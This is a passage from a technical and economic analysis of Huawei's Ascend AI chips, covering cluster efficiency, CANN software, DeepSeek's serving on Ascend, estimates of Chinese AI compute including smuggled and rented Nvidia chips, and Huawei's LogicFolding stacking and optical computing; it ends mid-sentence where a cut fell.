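Huawei's efficiency claims are hard to reconcile. Its chairman said that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers. According to a Huawei simulation, building the cluster from systems of about 4,000 chips would raise utilization, the share of peak throughput that training actually uses, by a factor of 2.75. Another executive said at the same event that utilization rises from 20 to 35 percent, a factor of 1.75 (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If communication takes 40 percent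 of the time, eliminating it would speed up training by a factor of only 1.67. A factor of 2.75 would require communication to take at least 64 percent of the time, or other improvements that Huawei did not mention.

It is also unclear whether anyone is running a full 8,192-chip SuperPoD. Huawei planned to show one publicly for the first time in July 2026 (Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026)). In September, it said its Ascend 950 systems were in commercial use but did not give their size. It also planned to offer 950 clusters through its cloud, in China from September 30 and abroad from November 30 (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)).

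### CANN and CUDA

Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN have a similar structure. In each, a driver controls the chip, a runtime manages memory and starts programs, and libraries supply kernels, which are small programs for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. Most AI developers work in the PyTorch framework, and an adapter passes their instructions to CANN.

Moving existing work to Ascend can be "almost friction-free", as Zuo and colleagues call it, only when CANN already has a fast kernel for every operation in the model. New models often contain new operations, and one slow kernel can leave most of the chip idle. Nvidia's kernels are better partly because leading AI companies have pushed its hardware to the limit for years and exposed weak points, which Nvidia then fixed in its software and its next chips.

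The Ascend 950 should be easier to program than its predecessors. On earlier Ascends, one instruction processed a whole row of numbers, and the programmer had to arrange the data to fit. In Nvidia's CUDA, programmers write instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs many threads together. The 950 supports both styles. It also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, so a program that needs 128 bytes from a scattered location no longer wastes three quarters of what it fetches.

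Huawei has made many components of CANN open source and connected it to popular tools for running models. It says 61 percent of CANN's developers now come from outside the company and over 5,200 people are active in the community each month. This is progress, but the community is small for software that Huawei wants a whole national industry to use.

Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They may have different users in mind. Shan and Patel studied the work of DeepSeek, whose engineers can write their own kernels and know exactly which operations their models need. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core programs, including ones for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between a model's experts. Epoch AI's description probably better fits the experience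 of a small company with an unusual model and no kernel specialists.

### Training and serving models on Chinese chips

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the two companies could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

Other developers have had more success. Huawei trained its own 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported utilization of about 30 percent. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware. These examples show that training on Ascend is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is competitive. Huawei had a strong incentive to make Pangu work regardless of expense, and an image generator is a much smaller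 project than a leading language model.

The evidence for serving models is much better. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports two hours of results on the 950DT. Requests averaged about 98,400 tokens of input, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and text then appeared at about 138 tokens a second for each user.

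Those response times depend heavily on caching. The system reused results from earlier requests for 97.2 percent of the input tokens, so it processed only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. At full load, each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second but computed only 26,000 of them. DeepSeek did not publish equivalent figures for Nvidia chips, but its code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so outsiders with access to both kinds of chip could compare them.

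The service still appears to make commercial sense. DeepSeek calculated revenue of 117.9 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, revenue would cover the purchase price of a $20,000 chip in about seven weeks of full use, before the cost of electricity, buildings and staff.

The machine's name, UBL128, suggests that it has 128 chips. If so, DeepSeek's results confirm that the 950DT and its software work well at that size, but they don't show how well the 8,192-chip SuperPoD works.

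Serving a model is an easier first step than training one. An operator can divide the traffic among many separate groups of chips, so a failure in one group affects only the requests sent to it. In training, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks, and one fault can halt them all. Training also needs additional kernels to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, and small numerical errors can build up over a long run.

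DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. For now, Chinese analysts say that Ascend chips run models for users while Nvidia chips train new ones (中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026)). Each Ascend chip that takes over live traffic can free Nvidia hardware for training, so Huawei's chips can help Chinese developers train larger models even if nobody trains on them.

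## How much AI computing power does China produce?

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make AI chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of about 23 million. Smaller Chinese designers probably raise China's total to about 1.1 million. Chinese companies can use much more computing power than that, because they also import, smuggle and rent Nvidia chips.

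### The estimate for 2026

Memory is Huawei's scarcest component, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could supply.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
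| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, and its sum of about 870,000 is close to Epoch AI's 880,000. Some of the inputs are weak, because the 950PR figure is a reported sales plan and the smuggling figures are guesses from two distributors' revenue. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. That report is only partly independent support for Epoch AI's total, because the 950PR plan already makes up half of it.

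Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are mostly B300s and Rubins, and average 3.9 H100-equivalents each. Huawei therefore produces 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches only 6 percent.

Huawei makes nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025. If Patel and colleagues were right about the mix of chips in 2025, the total computing power of the chips it makes grows by only about 60 percent, because half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have about two thirds of the 910C's throughput.

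H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, and Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth. The chips in the table would have as much bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6 percent of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Nvidia. Huawei is closer in bandwidth partly because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit throughput of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a company four years behind has a sevenfold gap in arithmetic but only a 2.3-fold gap in bandwidth. The B300's advantages over the 950DT are close to these ratios. Counting Huawei's weaker software would widen the gap.

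### Output with only Chinese HBM

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Nvidia makes nearly 200 times as much computing power as those chips provide. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM, and Nvidia to make nearly 100 million. It splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

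| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The gap in memory shrinks as CXMT and XMC devote more wafers to HBM and waste fewer of them. The gap in computing power per gigabyte grows because that ratio is rising for Nvidia's chips and falling for Huawei's. Epoch AI models Nvidia's Rubin Ultra as having slightly more throughput and less memory than Rubin. Huawei's 960DT has twice the throughput of the 950DT but three times the memory of the 950DT's 96 GB version, so its computing power per gigabyte is a third lower.

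If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would trail Nvidia in computing power by a factor of only 2.7 in 2026, but by a factor of 9 in 2028. Chip performance therefore becomes almost as large an obstacle as memory by 2028. The exact 2028 factor depends on the Rubin Ultra, whose memory Nvidia has not settled.

The 2026 figure also depends on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast HBM capacity only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters. They seem reasonable, because CXMT was still sending out HBM3E samples in October. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's output with Chinese HBM through 2028.

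Huawei sped up its chip roadmap in September 2026, but Epoch AI still expected it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The new roadmap aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold, partly by improving performance at low precision. A measure of computing power based on 8-bit throughput may miss some of that gain.

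### Could more memory close the gap by 2030?

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible.

Huawei might also run short of logic dies. It would need about 11 million Ascend 960s, each with roughly twice the silicon of a 950. If each chip needed four 400 mm² dies and SMIC got 50 working dies from each wafer, Huawei would use about 73,000 wafers a month, more than the highest estimate of China's advanced capacity for 2026.

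Epoch AI roughly estimated Huawei's AI chip production in 2030, using optimistic assumptions. It assumed that Chinese companies would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumed that Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, with 16 petaflops at 4-bit precision and 384 GB of memory. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Even if Nvidia's production stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

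This is a scenario rather than a forecast, because Huawei has not published specifications for the 980. Some analysts expect China's DRAM capacity to reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. With that capacity and the other assumptions unchanged, Huawei's output would be about 8 to 13 million.

### Why other estimates differ

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated Huawei's output under a median case and a deliberately aggressive one, and used both to argue for keeping American export controls. The market research firm IDC counts shipments within China, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites IDC's figures via Reuters.

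| Source | What it counts | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, in McGuire | China's production in 2025 | 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Huawei's shipments in 2025 | 805,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | Ascend 910Cs in 2026, with Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei's production in 2026 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Huawei's production in 2026 | 2 million |
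| Epoch AI | Huawei's production in 2026, with all memory | 1.5 million |
| IDC, in AdValorem | Huawei's shipments in China, first half of 2026 | 572,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure was almost certainly lower than Huawei's total shipments. According to IDC, Huawei shipped over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 alone. The department may have left out chips with dies from TSMC, which would explain part of the difference.

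Epoch AI's total is higher than Patel and colleagues' because it includes the 950PR and chips with foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues counted only chips with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's comparable figure is 240,000, slightly below theirs.

In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei produces about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, almost the same as in Epoch AI's estimate. McGuire's case includes half a million more Huawei chips than Epoch AI's, but he also expected Nvidia to make more chips, 6.75 million instead of 5.9 million. Huawei's share falls to 2 percent in 2027 in this case, as Nvidia's chips improve.

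IDC's count is consistent with Epoch AI's 1.5 million only if Huawei ships over 900,000 chips in the second half of 2026, about 60 percent more than in the first half. That is plausible, because the 950DT arrived late in the year. If Huawei falls short, weak demand is unlikely to be the reason, because Huawei reportedly put its overseas sales plans on hold as demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

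### What Chinese companies can use

The most detailed count of the chips available to Chinese companies is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It adds up every legal and illegal source:

| Source of chips | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
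| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading designers had sold worldwide. Chinese designers supplied only a third of the total, often using foreign dies and memory. Huawei accounted for 78 percent of that third, Alibaba's T-Head for 8 percent, and Cambricon for 5 percent.

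A separate ChinaTalk analysis worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share results until they had finished, but the second warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Nearly half of China's legally imported computing power comes from about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. The table therefore understates how useful these imports are for running chatbots.

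Imports have continued in 2026. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of the year, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier but still more than Huawei's 572,000. Huawei's chairman said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That may have become true since June, or he may have been using a different measure. Chip counts are also a poor measure of computing power here. Nvidia's chips would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, less than a third of what Huawei's shipments add, but about twice as much as Huawei's if they were all H200s, which have the same throughput as H100s.

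**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, higher than ChinaTalk's, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000. Half of that comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It based a second estimate on the number of sellers in China and the volume each handles.

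The two methods gave roughly similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, but both rely on guesses about what nobody has observed. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips are from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation.

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers and use them over the internet. Rented chips are the largest category in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain, because cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. The largest item in the category is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

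ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data. This objection seems weak because chips that train a model mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

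Official Chinese figures cover all computing power installed in the country, regardless of who made the chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A later government speech gave a total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year. At the same precision, that would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. But capacity would then have doubled in six months, while IDC had forecast growth of only about a third. The government may have changed its definition or counted at a lower precision.

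### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's size from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because the heat a building can shed limits how much power its chips can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four were running by August 2026.

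Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened, and estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are full, the reported average for the area. The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

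That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building with Ascend 950s should open.

At least one Chinese site is probably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by late 2027. Epoch AI's projection seems to assume that the campus will be filled with Ascend 910Cs, which would take about 350,000 more of them. That is most of the 910Cs it expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the site will probably need newer chips or fill up more slowly.

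China has less trouble providing buildings and electricity than making chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. The American lead in data centers is a little over twofold, far smaller than Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in making chips for them.

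## Could stacked, optical or other new kinds of chip close the gap?

Huawei already sells a phone with a stacked processor and plans to use the same technique in an AI chip around 2030. Stacking could make that chip much more powerful without finer lithography, but Nvidia expects to stack denser silicon two years earlier. Optical chips, chips that compute inside memory, transistors made from new materials and brain-inspired chips are further from replacing today's AI chips. Chinese universities have built working examples of each, mostly for small or specialized tasks.

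### How LogicFolding works

An ordinary processor has one layer of transistors, with wiring above it. Huawei's stacking technique, LogicFolding, divides the circuits between two layers of silicon, so some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long distance across one. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, argues that designers should try to reduce the time signals take as well as the size of transistors. She calls this tau scaling, after the Greek letter engineers use for delay.

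Both the resistance and the capacitance of a wire grow with its length, so the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers speed up long wires by adding small amplifiers called buffers, which take up space and use power. Shorter wires need fewer buffers. Huawei says that folding a typical processor core shortened its wires by about 30 percent and removed more than half of the buffers that distribute the clock signal. The maximum clock speed rose by only 13 percent, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, partly because the transistors did not get faster.

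Hybrid bonding provides the many connections that the two layers need. The factory takes two wafers, each with copper pads set into an insulating surface, and polishes them until they are almost perfectly flat. It aligns them face to face and presses them together so that the insulating surfaces stick. Heat then makes the copper expand, and the facing pads fuse.

Huawei spaces these pads 1.5 micrometers apart, which allows about 440,000 connections per square millimeter. Solder bumps 40 micrometers apart would allow only 625. On a die of about 120 mm², Huawei's spacing gives 53 million connections, close to the 50 million the company reports. Only 10 to 15 percent carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), and most of the rest help distribute power.

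The pads are still about twice as far apart as the wires in the chip's top metal layer, so some signals have to take a detour to reach a pad. Huawei has reduced the pad spacing to 1 micrometer in test chips for 2027 and wants to reduce it to 0.72 micrometers, the same as the wire spacing, within three years.

### What Huawei's phone chip achieves

The first mass-produced LogicFolding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a folding phone on September 7, 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). In its papers, Huawei calls the chip Kirin 2026 and reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimeter, 54 percent more than its predecessor's 155 million.

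Those figures are not comparable with the densities that analysts usually publish. Huawei calculates the density of one layer as:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

For SMIC's N+3 process, with a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, this calculation gives 154 million. Ahmad and Wagner put the same process at 113 million, because the usual method allows for a typical mix of small and large cells. The same ratio lowers the new chip's figure from 238 million to about 175 million, which is below the 224 million that TSMC's N3P fits into a single layer.

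Huawei also calculates transistor density using the chip's footprint rather than its total silicon area. The new chip has two dies, so on Huawei's own scale it averages 119 million transistors per square millimeter of silicon, fewer than its predecessor. SemiAnalysis made the same objection, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Measured by footprint, AMD's stacked MI450X would reach 460 million transistors per square millimeter, while SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's long-term target at 295 million.

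The "1.4 nm" headlines come from that target. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Huawei would start making 1.4 nm chips by 2031, three years after TSMC. SMIC's shares rose more than 18 percent the day of the announcement. But the transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm class, and only their number above each square millimeter would match a 1.4 nm process. The chip would trail a true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost, according to Epoch AI.

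Huawei's roadmap rises slowly to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two full layers of N+3 could hold at most about 310 million. Two layers of the projected N+4 process would reach about 375 million, and two of N+5 about 445 million. To reach 400 million, Huawei therefore needs either a process two generations beyond its current one or a third layer of transistors.

Huawei's best-known power-efficiency figure is 41 percent, but its meaning changed between the May and July versions of the paper. The May version described a 41 percent gain in power efficiency for the main processor cores, which would mean about 29 percent less power for the same work. In the July version, He Tingbo called it a 41 percent reduction in power at equal performance, which is a considerably larger improvement.

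She published more measurements in September, in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026). At equal performance, power fell by 58 percent in the graphics processor and 66 percent in the NPU, the part of the chip that runs AI models. The NPU did the same work at a 63 percent lower clock speed, so it must have done about 2.7 times as much per cycle. Its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts.

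The power a circuit uses is roughly proportional to the square of its voltage, so the lower voltage alone would save 58 percent. Shorter wires may have helped to lower the voltage, but a circuit that runs so much more slowly can use a lower voltage even without stacking. Most of the NPU's saving therefore probably comes from using more silicon and running it more slowly. This works well in a phone, but an AI chip that has to deliver as much computing power as possible can't slow down in the same way.

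Independent teardowns suggest that Huawei has not yet stacked much logic on top of other logic. Each die in the Kirin 9050 Pro measures about 121 mm². The upper die holds most of the arithmetic circuits, and the lower one holds mainly cache, the fast memory inside a processor, along with input and output circuits. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi compares the chip to AMD's processors with stacked cache, though Huawei's connections are much denser. Major blocks also span both dies, with a core's cache directly below the circuits that use it.

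The upper die seems to use SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one the older N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Putting cache on an older process is sensible, because cache gains little from the newest one. But using one layer for cache also makes the phone chip weaker evidence that Huawei can stack two layers of hot, busy logic.

The phone chip is still an advance. The research firm Bernstein called it an underestimated breakthrough that narrows Huawei's gap with Apple's phone chips from four years to three, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Skeptics mostly dispute how new the idea is. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* found little new in it. Nvidia and TSMC said the industry had stacked chips for a decade, according to Caixin (2026). But splitting a single block between layers goes further than most earlier products, which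 stacked separate blocks.

### Why large stacks are hard to make

A stack needs two working dies, which makes the low yield of large dies an even bigger problem. The table shows how many of 100 stacked pairs of dies would work at the defect density in Epoch AI's earlier example, before any losses from bonding.

| Die size | Working dies | Working stacks, dies paired at random | Working stacks, dies tested first |
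|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 12 | 35 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 1.5 | 12 |

As with HBM, testing dies before stacking them avoids wasting good dies by joining them to defective ones. This would increase the output of phone-sized stacks by about 40 percent and that of the largest stacks eightfold.

However, the factory can only choose which dies to pair if it first cuts at least one of the wafers into dies, as in die-to-wafer bonding. Huawei's July paper lists wafer-to-wafer bonding among its keywords. That method is fast and accurate because it joins two whole wafers in one step, but each die is bonded to whichever die lies opposite. The factory can get slightly more working stacks by pairing wafers whose defects happen to line up.

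Folded logic is also hard to test. When a circuit is split between two dies, neither half works on its own, so designers have to add circuits just for testing. Test probes can also scratch the die's surface, which has to be smooth for bonding.

Redundancy is probably the more practical solution. Designers can switch off faulty cores and include spare rows in a cache. The vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, need spares too. Bùi reports about 80,000 of them in the lower die. Huawei's paper gives a failure rate below 100 per million, which could mean an average of up to eight bad vias per chip. It also reports that 99.9 percent of failures can be repaired. At those rates, over 99 percent of chips would have no faulty vias after repair.

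This may be what Huawei means when it reports a yield of about 100 percent "with smart redundancy". The figure can hardly describe the whole chip, because the dies have defects of their own. He Tingbo also said the phone chip's overall yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin. That is possible if SMIC has reduced its defects or if the lower die, with its easily repaired cache, rarely fails. But Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, which may be a sign that yields are still low.

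### Heat

A phone chip with a 121 mm² die draws perhaps 10 watts, or about 8 watts per square centimeter. An AI chip that drew 600 watts and had two 400 mm² dies side by side would have to shed 75 watts per square centimeter. If one die were stacked on the other, the same power would have to leave through half the area, at 150 watts per square centimeter, and heat from the lower die would first have to pass through the upper one.

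Shorter wires reduce total heat. The energy saving could be large, since Huawei says that moving data accounts for more than 80 percent of the energy used by a module of its phone chip. But He Tingbo concedes that tau scaling aims to save time, not energy. If designers use the saved time to raise the clock speed, power consumption can rise.

Heat also bends the stack, because copper and silicon expand by different amounts. Intel's Lakefield, an early stacked processor for laptops, had problems with heat and yield, according to Caixin. Design software is another constraint, since most programs for placing circuits and routing wires are designed for a single layer of transistors. Huawei expects work on the software, alignment and warping to take another three to five years.

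### Memory on top of logic

For AI, stacking memory on a processor could matter more than stacking logic. In today's AI chips, the HBM sits beside the logic die, so all data must enter through the die's edge. As a die gets larger, its edge grows more slowly than the area available for compute. Doubling a square die from 400 mm² to 800 mm² doubles the room for arithmetic circuits but lengthens the perimeter by only 41 percent, from 80 mm to 113 mm.

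Stacking logic on logic makes this worse, because it adds more circuits behind the same edge. Bonding memory to the face of the die avoids the problem, because the number of connections then grows with the die's area. At Huawei's current spacing, a 400 mm² die has room for almost 180 million connections. If only a tenth carried signals, there would still be about 18 million, compared with 1,024 data lines for a stack of HBM3E. Many short connections can also run at lower speed, which saves energy.

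Stacking memory on logic could suit China, because CXMT makes far more ordinary DRAM than HBM. But the memory and logic dies would have to be designed for each other. DRAM also has to refresh its data more often when it gets hot, which is a serious drawback when it sits on a processor that draws hundreds of watts. One memory die holds far less than a stack of eight, so a large model would still need HBM or more chips. Huawei's roadmap does not make memory on logic a main technique until after 2030.

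### Can China buy the bonding tools?

China can still buy most of the machines for a two-layer stack. Epoch AI lists the tools that align, polish and bond wafers as free of export controls. The wafer-to-wafer bonders come mainly from the Austrian company EV Group. Export controls cover the tools that fill through-silicon vias and some that etch them, but those controls matter more for stacks of three or more layers, where signals have to pass through the silicon in the middle.

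Sources disagree about whether export controls cover die-to-wafer bonders, which would let Huawei test its dies before bonding them. Epoch AI lists the machines as uncontrolled. A Taiwanese professor quoted by TechSoda says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them, and that Huawei chose wafer-to-wafer bonding for this reason. Sales figures partly support Epoch AI. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of die-to-wafer bonders, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Besi also sells simpler machines, so the increase may have little to do with hybrid bonding.

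Chinese toolmakers are preparing replacements. Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Piotech also makes bonding equipment. These tools and YMTC's experience bonding flash memory wafers make stacking a much more realistic route for China than EUV, at least for two layers.

### Nvidia plans to stack first

Huawei intends to refine LogicFolding in phones for several years before introducing it to AI chips with the Ascend 990 around 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would give over 500 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint, nearly four times as many as an unstacked Ascend on N+4.

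By the same method, two full layers of N+4 would give the Ascend 990 about 275 million, and two layers of N+5 nearly 330 million. Stacking could reduce Nvidia's advantage in density from nearly fourfold to less than twofold. But Nvidia may be shipping Feynman's successor by then, and will be able to place more stacks side by side in TSMC's larger packages.

Rivals can also adopt LogicFolding, Huawei's version of the technique. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that the American chip designer Qualcomm would license the patents behind it (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). This suggests that LogicFolding is valuable, but a company with access to TSMC can apply it to better transistors than Huawei's.

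Stacking also does little to increase the total computing power China can make, because a second layer uses up wafers just as a larger package does. It helps by making better use of that silicon, through faster connections and lower power, and by reducing the number of packages and network links needed. If wafers become the bottleneck again, stacking won't solve Huawei's shortage.

### Computing with light

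An optical chip represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. Tiny structures multiply the numbers by weakening or delaying parts of the light by set amounts, and the beams then overlap, which adds the results. A single pass can carry out thousands of multiplications almost instantly, with little energy lost as heat. The structures are usually hundreds of nanometers wide, so older lithography can make them.

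Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip, described in Nature in 2023, combines an optical part with analog electronics. Its developers reported 4.6 quadrillion operations a second and more than a thousand times the energy efficiency of leading processors. The chip performed simple tasks, sorting photographs into three categories with 82 percent accuracy and classifying small pictures of clothing with 85.5 percent accuracy.

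A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University went further with LightGen, presented in Science in December 2025. LightGen has millions of optical neurons and can generate images, remove noise from them and change their style. Including the time and energy needed to get data in and out, the team measured its speed and energy efficiency at more than 100 times those of leading electronic chips.

These comparisons apply to networks designed around what the optics can do. A language model alternates between multiplication and other operations that light handles badly, so the chip must keep converting light into electrical signals and back. If multiplication takes 80 percent of the time, even an infinitely fast optical multiplier makes the whole model only five times faster. The parameters must also still come from memory, so faster arithmetic would do little to speed up decode.

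The American company Lightmatter built a more general optical processor, which it described in Nature in 2025. It ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary chips, at 65.5 trillion operations a second and about 80 watts. That is roughly 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at 16-bit precision, so the processor did not have the specialized chips' huge advantage in efficiency.

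### Computing inside memory

Analog in-memory computing does calculations where the data is stored, so the data doesn't have to move between memory and processor. A grid of memory cells stores a matrix, and each cell's electrical conductance represents one number. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, the current through each cell equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up. The grid can multiply the matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without fetching any parameters. Resistive memory, whose cells keep their conductance when the power is off, can be made with mature manufacturing processes.

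Low precision has always been the main weakness, because conductances drift and vary from cell to cell. In October 2025, a team at Peking University reported a way around it in Nature Electronics. Its chips solve systems of equations, which is the reverse of multiplying by a matrix:

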